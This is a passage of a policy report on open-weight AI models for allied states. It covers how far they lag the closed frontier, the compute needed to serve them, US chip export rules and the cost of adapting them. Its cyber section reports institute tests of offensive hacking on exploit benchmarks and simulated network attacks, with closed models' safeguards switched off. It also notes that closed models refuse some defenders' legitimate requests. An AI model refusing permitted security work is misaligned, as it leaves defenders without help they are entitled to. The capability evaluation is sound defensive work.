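Private tests are also biased, sometimes in ways that make open models look worse than they are. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. If the host installs a model incorrectly, its scores can drop without anyone noticing. Some private questions have also been exposed to closed developers. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles pass through closed companies' servers whenever someone tests those companies' models.

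These biases probably don't account for the whole difference. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check its installation. It still estimated a lag of eight months. A ministry's own files and software also resemble a private test more than a public one, since no developer has trained on them. The longer figure is safer for planning.

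### Cyber ability

The British and American testing institutes have measured hacking ability more closely than any other skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compared open and closed models on short tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. On the 70 short tasks, which each need a particular skill, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.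 CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 probably led all open-weight models on cyber at its release but was still significantly below the strongest closed American models.

The two institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July, a few days before Moonshot posted the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these scores:

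- On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.
- K3 reached the most serious outcome that ExploitBench measures on none of the 41 tasks. The leading closed models reached it on 20, on average.
- On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11. The strongest American models completed 28.5.
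- K3 finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. The two best closed models did so in six and seven attempts out of ten.

K3 was the best open model on these tests but far behind the best closed ones. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and listed several caveats. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they ran only some of their tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, which leaves a wide margin of error. The simulated network has no active defenders and contains a deliberate path for the attacker. The institutes also switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the gap may be smaller than the scores suggest for defenders whose legitimate requests a closed model refuses.

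Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts K3 closer to the frontier on one test. At the end of 2025, every model Irregular had publicly evaluated scored zero on its CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026, and K3 could do so by the summer. Irregular still found the strongest closed models clearly ahead on the hardest evaluations, and thinks the remaining gap is due less to security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. AISI's results fit this, since the lag was longer on the ranges than on the short tasks.

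Later measurements have not shown much further narrowing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared Moonshot's new model with an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger defences. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest range. Moonshot had published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while open models had become more capable.

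The lag exceeds Epoch's general average in areas other than cyber as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of interpreting photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open models were also about seven months behind.

AISI regards the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability, without safeguards, from an open model. An ally without that access gets no head start, because its defenders and the attackers can download the open model on the same day.

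### Turning months into a gap

A lag in months doesn't tell a country how much worse its model is. That also depends on how fast the frontier moved during those months:

gap ≈ rate of progress × lag

Epoch's May figures put open models 8 points and four months behind closed ones, which implies that closed models improve by 2 points a month. If closed models improved twice as fast and open models stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points, about twice the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The usual measure, the lag in months, would stay the same even though users of open models would be twice as far behind in capability.

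However, 2 points a month is too high a rate for that period. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at its release in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 in April 2026, so the closed frontier gained about one point a month over eight and a half months. The mismatch comes from Epoch's rule for ties, which shortens the lag without changing the gap in points. The strict six-month lag implies a rate of 1.3 points a month, much closer to the actual one. With either lag, doubling the rate doubles the gap in points.

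The pace of progress does seem to have roughly doubled since then. In October, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Fable 5.1, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place above them (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Three weeks later, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and noted that this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). From GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.2, the frontier gained about 16 points in six and a half months, or 2.4 a month. Epoch recalculates its scores as new results arrive, and OpenAI's o3 moved from 144 to 147 between the October 2025 and May 2026 tables, so comparisons across editions can be off by a few points, which is too little to explain the change in pace.

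Raschka's figures, which use a different scale, support the same conclusion. The leading closed score rose by roughly 14 points between June and the start of September 2026, and by 31 points over the next three months.

Open developers have so far offset some of this by shortening their lag. If K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, as it is on Artificial Analysis's, it is 8 points behind Fable 5.2, the same gap as in the spring. So although the lag is only half the strict figure from the spring, users of open models are no closer to the frontier in capability. American open models are further behind. Ergo trails by nearly six months, or about 14 points at 2.4 points a month.

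Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by the length of the tasks that models can finish. It uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla, which promotes open models, puts the lag at 4.4 months and finds that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the doubling time halved, the same lag would make the ratio about 3.

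How much such a ratio matters depends on the task. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks of up to eight hours, and that closed models have the advantage on tasks of eight to twelve hours. Cloutier and colleagues likewise consider K3 and GLM-5.3 good enough for many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They say this was never true of R1.

Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about eleven months, but Dborin's straight-line trend is a reason to doubt that they will.

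### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these measurements count the lag from when a closed model becomes available, or at least when outsiders can test it. Its developer may have used it internally for months by then. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, so its estimate may be too low. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with private models.

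Measuring the lag from public release can understate it, as it does for Anthropic's models. AISI was testing Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that it and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. The public got Fable, a more limited version of Mythos, in June, and Raschka measures this generation's lag from that release. That measurement omits about two months in which Anthropic and a few selected outsiders already had the stronger model.

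Open developers also hold models back, though sometimes only briefly. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro as a service in October and posted the weights in November, the same order it had followed with K3. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far ahead the internal models of open or closed developers are of their released ones. This internal lead makes no difference to an ally that wants to buy the best model on sale, but it matters a good deal to one comparing its own abilities with those of the American or Chinese state, since either government may have access to models that nobody can buy.

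### Four futures for allies

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), published in October by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, also sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and the size of the gap. It calls the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four possible worlds: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

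In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy, partly because the laboratories learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret. American export controls on chips hold, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows quickly. Washington then has the motive and the means to ration the best systems, as it briefly did in June 2026. Winter-Levy expects allied governments to lobby for special access and the public to lose access. An open-weight copy would still run, but it would be a poor substitute, and an allied country's best protection would be to control something that the American AI industry needs.

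Tiered Access is a scenario in which the premium is large but progress is slow. Allies would still need Washington's permission to use the best models, and their tier would matter, as it did under the Biden administration's chip rule. But they would have time to negotiate, or to build their own models before the frontier got too far ahead.

Transform or Die fits a world where AI progresses quickly and closed models are only slightly better than open ones. Every country could download something close to the best model, but so could its rivals and any criminal with enough chips. A saved copy would be out of date within months, so the countries that could replace models quickly and reorganise their work around them would do well.

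If AI progress is slow and frontier models are only slightly more useful than open ones, open weights come close to solving the problem of transferring capability to allies. Adopt for Advantage describes this case well. A downloaded model stays useful for years, and the gains go to whoever puts it to work first.

Winter-Levy warns that the two variables are not fully independent, because progress that comes from ever more compute may also favour the country with the most chips, and that the world can move from one scenario to another. Measurements for 2026 show fast progress, but the size of the premium depends on the task. For office work and much programming it is already small, which matches Transform or Die. For long cyber operations, open models trail a quickly moving frontier by five to seven months, which looks more like Chokepoint World. Different ministries in the same country can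 therefore face different scenarios at the same time.

Since nobody can be sure which scenario will occur, Winter-Levy looks for policies that help in several of them. The main one is holding a chokepoint in the AI supply chain, which is useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. Taiwan has one because it invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, before anyone could have known that AI would depend on them. Allies without a chokepoint would have to choose what to build while the direction of progress is still unclear, and Winter-Levy thinks those who wait for certainty may be too late.

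## The computing power needed to run open models

Any government can download Kimi K3, but the smallest Nvidia machine that runs it is a server with eight B300 chips. Running one copy mainly requires enough memory. Supporting a whole civil service also requires enough throughput, the number of tokens the machines can process each second, which can take from a few dozen to several thousand chips depending on the setup.

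### One working copy

While a model runs, its weights sit in the chips' own fast memory, so the first sum is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes of memory at 4 bits each and 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips, such as Nvidia B200s, has 1.54 terabytes. In theory, the 4-bit version fits in one such server and the 8-bit version needs two.

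In practice the 4-bit version doesn't fit either. The file is 1.56 terabytes, because the 4-bit format carries some overhead and a few layers use higher precision. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of one of the free programs that run the model, gives 16 B200s as the minimum and warns that K3 "can barely fit" in one server of eight B300s, which have 288 gigabytes each. The deployment guide for SGLang, the other main program, lists these setups for a single copy:

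| Chip | Chips | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 1 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 | 1 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | 2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 | 2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend A3 series | 32 | 4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 series | 32 | 4 |

The chips also need working memory. As a model reads a conversation, it stores intermediate results in a cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new word. K3's weights take up about 195 gigabytes of each B300 and leave about 93. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), the cache takes about 27 kilobytes per token, and in the simplest setup every chip holds a full copy, so there is room for roughly 3.4 million tokens. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI chips, puts the figure at 3.25 million. When SemiAnalysis ran long coding sessions on such a server, throughput stopped rising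 once more than eight sessions were active. The cache overflowed, and the server could reuse less than 10 per cent of its earlier work instead of a possible 95 per cent, so it had to reprocess about 18 times as much text.

Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them, eight times the B300 minimum, because a large group of linked chips handles K3's many sub-networks more efficiently than a small one.

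Smaller models are much easier to fit in memory. A.X K2, the successor to the Korean model A.X K1, needs 646 gigabytes at 8 bits and 370 gigabytes with most of it stored at 4 bits, so either version fits in one B200 server. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives average scores on eleven tests of 78.95 for the larger version and 78.19 for the smaller one, which lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests. A ministry that mainly wants summaries and translations would hardly notice the difference.

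### Serving 100,000 officials

If 100,000 officials each used 200,000 tokens a day, including input and output, they would use 20 billion tokens a day, or about 231,000 a second on average. The number of chips needed to handle that load depends on which published processing speed is used.

| Test | Tokens per second per chip | Chips for the average load | Power | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
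| Lambda, 16 B200s | 93 | 2,483 | 4.5 MW | $37 million |
| SGLang guide, 64 chips | about 3,000 | 78 | 140 kW | $1.5 million |
| SemiAnalysis, B200, AI agents | 3,976 | 59 | 106 kW | $0.9 million |
| SemiAnalysis, GB300, AI agents | 8,047 | 29 | 52 kW | $0.6 million |

The power column assumes 1.8 kilowatts per chip, roughly what Nvidia's current servers draw at full load, before cooling. The costs are based on what a very large cloud company pays to own and run a chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* puts this at $2.26 an hour for a B300, and its B200 results imply about $1.70 an hour for that chip. A government would pay more and would also need staff.

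The fastest and slowest measured results differ by a factor of more than 80. Lambda, an American cloud company, sent 32 simultaneous requests to two linked servers. Each request had 8,192 tokens of random text and asked for 2,048 tokens back. Nothing in one request could be reused for another. Each user got about nine tokens a second and waited more than nine seconds, on average, for the first one.

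SemiAnalysis replayed recorded sessions of a coding agent, which resends nearly the same long text at every step. The servers took most of that text from the cache, and the total includes those tokens even though they take little computation to process. The measured speeds are therefore higher than officials would get if they uploaded a new document each time.

The SGLang test is more useful for planning. Like Lambda's test, it reused no earlier work, but it ran on 64 chips and was about 30 times faster per chip. Part of the difference comes from newer chips and part from tuning for total output at the expense of each user's speed, but the result supports Moonshot's advice to use a large group of chips. The guide's developers have not yet completed a full serving test of their large setups on the final weights, so a ministry should test its own workload before buying.

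Officials also don't spread their work over 24 hours. If all their use falls within eight hours, the load triples to about 694,000 tokens a second. At the SGLang speed, that takes 232 chips, or 29 servers, which would draw about 420 kilowatts and cost about $4.6 million a year, or $46 per official. At Lambda's speed, the same load takes about 7,400 chips and 13 megawatts.

Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for access to the model. With Lambda's mix of four input tokens to one output token, the average price is $5.40 per million, and the 20 billion daily tokens come to about $39 million a year. That is close to the cost of running the model around the clock at Lambda's speed, so a country that buys chips and runs them with standard settings saves almost nothing, but it gets a service that the supplier can't withdraw. Woodward and Rogoyski consider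 control over inference a form of sovereignty that smaller states can achieve, unlike training frontier models at the leaders' pace, and the cost at the SGLang speed supports their view.

### What agents do to the sum

AI agents use far more tokens than people typing questions. In the sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the median step had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the median session had 65 steps. Multiplying the medians gives roughly 9.3 million tokens per session, which is what 46 of the officials in the example use in a day.

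If each of the 100,000 officials started one such session a day, the load would be about 10.7 million tokens a second. Serving it would take about 2,700 B200s or 1,330 GB300s at SemiAnalysis's speeds. The B200s would draw nearly five megawatts and cost about $41 million a year. Five sessions a day per official would take more than 13,000 B200s. Agents can work through the night, which spreads the load.

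The calculation also assumes that the cache works well, which takes engineering. This is harder with K3 than with most models, because three-quarters of its attention layers keep a running state that each new token overwrites. The serving program has to save copies of that state at well-chosen points, or it can't return to an earlier part of the text. A second method splits the cache between the chips instead of copying it to all of them, and LMSYS reports that this gives eight chips about 7.9 times the cache space.

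### Hosting, owning and controlling chips

Epoch AI estimates that all countries other than the United States and China share about a fifth of the AI compute delivered since 2022. How much of its portion a country can rely on depends on what "having chips" means.

- Chips on national soil may belong to a foreign company, often an American or Chinese one. The host country's police can enter the building and its courts can hear disputes, but an order from Washington to the operator can still stop the service.
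- Chips that a national body owns are safer. The Swiss national supercomputing centre owns the Nvidia machine that trained Apertus, and no foreign operator can lock it out.
- Chips free of foreign licence conditions are very rare. American rules follow an American chip after its sale, including when the owner resells it or changes its use.

Data centres that a government builds with American firms can fall under any of these headings, depending on the contract.

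The European Union's planned gigafactories would mostly add chips that Europeans own. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five of these large public-private data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. An early call for interest drew 76 proposals from 16 member states. At SemiAnalysis's B200 speed, 100,000 chips could run about 3.7 million agent sessions like those above each day. That is a substantial amount for public services and research, but OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Unless the builders find another supplier, the gigafactories would also use American chips, so every expansion would depend on American licensing policy. Some of the capacity would go to training models, which needs more chips at one time than serving them does.

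### From three tiers to five countries

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and later added countries that it suspected of passing them on. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, extended them to the whole world with its three-tier *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The 18 favoured allies could buy advanced chips without applying for a licence. There was also an exception for small amounts of compute, open to every country not under an arms embargo, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

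In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The old text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. In January 2026 BIS changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced chips, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

The November 2026 rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

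*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips, and for related software and technology, sent to or transferred within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, an American treaty ally. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Secretary determined that these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

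Buyers in the five countries don't need a licence if they or their parent company are headquartered in the United States, though the seller must report the sale. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre near Kuala Lumpur while the Malaysian government waits for permission to buy the same chips. The exemption makes sense as a measure against smuggling, since the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it also favours American-owned data centres, which give the host country the least control.

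A separate part of the rule applies everywhere, including in close allies. Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with), which is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. A German state-owned cloud that rented a thousand H100s to the local subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker would exceed the threshold.

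The rule repeals most of the three-tier system, including the special export category for the weights of advanced closed models. BIS kept the provision that gives it authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are shipped.

### What a licence can demand

A licence lets BIS set conditions on how the buyer uses the chips. It can name the permitted user and purpose, restrict resale, and require reports. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Data centres and exporters must also check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Officials can also inspect sites, as Commerce Department agents and Singapore police did at Megaspeed.

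Such conditions require a Brazilian or Thai ministry to tell a foreign government what its data centre is for and who uses it. A health service may accept this, but a defence ministry will probably object.

The rule does not switch off chips that are already running, but it does cover later events, such as a resale within the country or a decision to start serving Chinese companies, even if the present owner took no part in the original purchase. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers. Data centres that already served such companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers several of BIS's claims about the legal status of those older arrangements contestable.

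The threat is therefore mainly to future chip deliveries. It is weaker than the order of June 2026, which cut off two models within days, but it works on any country that expects to buy more chips. Congress may add to it. One of the Senate proposals would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure they stay where it authorised them to go.

### AMD, Huawei and the cost of switching

AMD is the easiest alternative to Nvidia. Eight of its MI355X chips hold a copy of K3, and vLLM supported them on the day Moonshot published the weights. Moonshot also chose K3's 4-bit format to suit many kinds of hardware. A second supplier helps with prices and shortages but not with export controls, because AMD is American and its chips fall under the same rules. Chips designed in other countries can also fall under these rules if their makers use American technology.

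Huawei's Ascend chips are the main option outside that system. The SGLang guide gives working setups for two Ascend generations, so a country could run K3 without Nvidia or AMD. A copy that fits on eight B300s needs 32 Ascend chips of either generation. SGLang also can't yet handle tool calls on Ascend chips, which agents need to search files or run programs. On the newer generation, the setup switches off the reuse of earlier text, which makes long agent sessions affordable. For now, Ascend machines are therefore better suited to answering questions and summarising documents than to running agents.

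The political risk of using Ascend chips may matter more than their speed. When BIS dropped the three-tier rule in May 2025, it also warned that using these chips anywhere in the world could breach American export controls. An ally that installed them would risk a dispute with its main supplier. It might also struggle to get enough of them, since the House Select Committee on China doubts that China can make frontier chips in the quantity it needs. Small test systems are a reasonable precaution, and they would give local engineers practice with different hardware before a crisis.

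### If deliveries stopped

Chips wear out slowly. Large cloud companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and the machines often work for longer. If a fraction f of a country's chips fails for good each year, the share still working after t years is

share working = (1 − f)^t

If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, 77 per cent are left after five years. If 10 per cent fail each year, 59 per cent are left. At the lower rate, a government that bought 30 per cent more chips than it needed could keep its service at full size for five years.

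New models are a bigger problem than failures. Kimi K2.5 had about one trillion weights and K3 has 2.8 trillion, so a data centre that held several copies of the first may hold only one of the second. Developers also write their software for the newest chips. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report on Hugging Face, describes running the model on chips released in 2024. SGLang ran it, but vLLM failed because of a memory fault, and the user notes that most official instructions assume newer hardware.

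SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists 70 tokens a second per chip for the H200 and 7,811 for the GB300 at the same speed per user. The real gap is probably smaller, because the H200 figure is the same at all three user speeds in the comparison, which suggests a single poorly tuned test. Still, 232 H200s can do far less than 232 of the newest chips, and a country whose deliveries had stopped would see its own chips become outdated.

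Better software can make up some of the loss. While preparing to run K3, the SGLang team raised the speed of a single conversation from 44 to 112 tokens a second without a new generation of chips. Adding a small model that predicts several words ahead, which K3 then checks all at once, raised it to about 423. The gains are smaller on a server full of users, but they still delay the point at which a fixed number of chips is no longer enough. However, most of this work happens abroad, and the developers have little reason to tune their software for hardware that everyone else has retired.

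The usefulness of an ageing fleet depends on how much a country wants to run. Of the 29 servers in the example, about 22 would still work after five years at the lower failure rate. They could handle twice the officials' average load and would slow down only at the busiest hours. But they could not run even one agent session a day for each official, with or without an embargo.

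## Adapting an open model through further training

A country that holds a model's weights can train the model in a neglected language, adapt it to the work of its courts, or change its answers about politics. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and cost almost nothing, while others update every weight and require a specialist team.

### From prompts to continued training

The cheapest way to change a model's answers is to write better instructions. A tax office can put its house rules and a few sample answers at the start of every request, and the effect is immediate. But instructions take up room in every request, and they can't teach the model a language it barely knows.

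In retrieval, a search program finds the passages relevant to a question and adds them to the request, so the model can answer from that text. When a law changes, staff replace the document, and confidential files never become part of the weights. But the model still has to read well. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the information company Thomson Reuters trained its own model from a Chinese one, reports that the documents the company works with routinely exceed 50,000 tokens. A judgment can also be sound in itself but still be the wrong answer because a later court overruled it.

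Small add-on weights are the lightest form of training. In the usual version, called LoRA, the original weights of a layer form a large grid, W, which stays fixed. Training adjusts only two thin grids, A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + B·A

A 4,096 by 4,096 grid contains 16.8 million weights. Two thin grids, each 4,096 by 16, contain about 131,000 in total, or 0.8 per cent as many. An operator can keep a small file of these weights for each ministry and switch between the files on a single running copy of the model.

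Fine-tuning uses worked examples, or pairs of answers in which experts have marked the better one. Continued training takes billions of tokens of new text and suits teaching a model a whole language or a large body of knowledge. In the table below, the chip figures for fine-tuning and continued training come from Thomson Reuters and are for a model with 397 billion weights. The other entries are rough guides.

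| Method | What changes | Data | Chips | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Nothing in the model | Written rules, a few examples | None beyond those running the model | Officials who know the task |
| Retrieval | Nothing in the model | The documents, kept up to date | Slightly more, as requests get longer | Software engineers |
| Add-on weights | A small extra file | Hundreds to thousands of examples | Enough to hold the model while it trains | One or two machine-learning engineers |
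| Fine-tuning | Existing weights, slightly | Thousands of examples or ranked pairs | 64 for less than a day | Engineers and subject experts |
| Continued training | All weights | Billions of tokens, including general text | 128 for 12 days | A specialist team |

### Why new training erases old skills

A language model's skills share weights, so the weights that help it write Python also help it summarise a court ruling. Training only on rulings adjusts those weights to reduce errors on rulings, even if the changes make the model worse at Python. Researchers have known of this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. In today's large models the loss is usually gradual, and a team will miss it unless it also tests skills that it didn't set out to change.

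Continued training does the most damage to what the developer added last, such as following instructions and using tools. One remedy is rehearsal, which means mixing general text into the new material. Another is merging, in which the team averages the weights from before and after the new training:

merged weights = α × (weights after) + (1 − α) × (weights before)

Chen and colleagues compared merging with gentler kinds of training, including small add-on weights, smaller adjustments at each step and shorter runs. Each preserved more general ability but taught the model less about law and news. After the later stages of training, none of these models beat one that had skipped continued training. The team then trained hard and merged, testing between 20 and 200 billion tokens and values of α from 0.1 to 1. The best results came from the strongest training with only a modest share of it kept.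 This evidence suggests that gentle training, the natural choice for a national laboratory worried about damaging its model, would waste compute.

They also dropped fine-tuning on worked examples as a separate stage, because it changed the model's behaviour too abruptly. Ranked pairs did less harm.

### What the Thomson experiment cost

Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that they considered roughly as capable as the frontier models of November 2025. The work had four stages.

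1. The Imperial team edited the model's political behaviour. The result was an intermediate model called Snowdon. This took about 210 chip-hours.
2. Continued training on 200 billion tokens took about 36,300 chip-hours. The data company DatologyAI helped to select the text from a pool of more than 19 trillion tokens. A third was the company's and other professional documents, a third was artificial rewritings of those documents, and a third was general text for rehearsal. The team then merged the result with Snowdon.
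3. Training on ranked pairs of answers took about 1,000 chip-hours.
4. Reinforcement learning took about 50,500 chip-hours. The tasks included full legal research assignments with the company's own search tools, and other AI models graded most of the answers.

The team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips and estimated that the final run cost under $450,000. The run used no more than 256 chips at once, and its recorded stages add up to 87,842 chip-hours over 21 days. That comes to at most $5.12 per chip-hour, about three times what a very large cloud company pays to own and run a B200, so the estimate is believable. Pretraining Korea's A.X K1 took 20 to 30 times as many chip-hours, on older chips.

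The final run was about 1 per cent of the programme's total cost of about $40 million. The rest went on staff, experts, outside partners and experiments, over a period much longer than the three months the team took to develop the released models. The technical team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists, but Thomson Reuters also credits hundreds of subject experts. In Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, the project's head, Jonathan Richard Schwarz, says that, by comparison, a billion dollars spent on training a model from scratch "might just produce something that is competitive".

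A government that copied the method would also need text to train on. Thomson Reuters owns decades of edited legal and news material. Few ministries have anything as clean, although courts, parliaments and health services hold large archives.

### What improved and what got worse

Chen and colleagues ran ten models on the same prompts and gave them the same tools on tests that allowed tools. These are some of the scores, out of 100.

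| Area | Qwen3.5 (base) | Snowdon | Thomson | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 76.5 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 76.2 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| General ability | 73.5 | 75.3 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| Long documents (part of general) | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
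| Factuality (part of general) | 76.2 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Coding (part of general) | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 66.8 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 33.5 | 83.8 | 82.8 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| Average of all 24 categories | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 79.5 |

Thomson scored 5.5 points higher than its base model and ranked second to Opus 4.8. Nearly two-thirds of that gain comes from three of the 24 categories: political neutrality, long documents, and a legal-agent test from the company Harvey. Without political neutrality and long documents, the average gain is 2.9 points.

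The jump on long documents is odd because almost all of it had already appeared in Snowdon, after a small edit aimed at political answers. It is not obvious how such an edit could improve a model's reading. A fault in how the base model ran on those tests seems at least as likely as a real improvement. Without that category, Thomson's gain in general ability shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.9.

The legal gains look more solid. Thomson rose from 70.6 to 85.7 on Harvey's test and from 86.8 to 90.8 on the American bar exam, but did not improve on LEXam, a set of law-school exam questions. Its long research reports in law, tax and journalism covered more of what experts wanted than the base model's did, but its citations supported its claims slightly less well in all three fields. Chen and colleagues present the citation result as a large improvement because they compare Thomson with Snowdon, whose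 citations had become much worse. An outside summary, *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, adds that Thomson trails GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 by about 15 points on factuality when the material comes from the open web.

The fall in coding is probably real but small, and legal training may not be the cause. On 731 repairs to real software, the score fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. On 89 command-line tasks, it fell from 54.0 to 48.3, a difference of about five tasks that chance could explain. But a smaller Thomson model, trained from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen, shows the same drop, and in both models the drop appeared at the political edit, before any training on the new legal text.

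Most of this evidence comes from the team that trained the model. Thomson Reuters wrote 20 of the benchmarks itself, with more than 11,000 items, and AI models graded much of the work. These benchmarks have the same advantage as other private tests, and the team removed test items from its own training text. But the team also chose what counted as good work. It wrote two of the seven legal tests that it presents as public. The average gain over the base model is 6.4 points on all seven tests and 4.9 points on the other five, and Harvey's test accounts for three of those 4.9 points. Outsiders can check some of this on the smaller model, *Thomson-1.0-Small*, whose weights are on Hugging Face under a licence that covers only academic and non-commercial use. The company has not released the large model.

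### How much the training added

Thomson Reuters also had 35 attorney editors compare Thomson with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 3,035 tasks that the editors wrote. They didn't know which system produced which answer. On legal tasks, they preferred Thomson in 54 to 64 per cent of comparisons, depending on the rival, and the rival in 26 to 33 per cent. The results were closer on general questions.

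Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals searched the web. The editors rated the answers about equally sound in law but found Thomson's more complete and more useful. When the team removed the legal tools and left only the news search, the editors preferred the full system on legal questions by 57 per cent to 24. Much of the advantage therefore came from retrieval, which needs no training. A justice ministry with a good archive could get that advantage before training a model.

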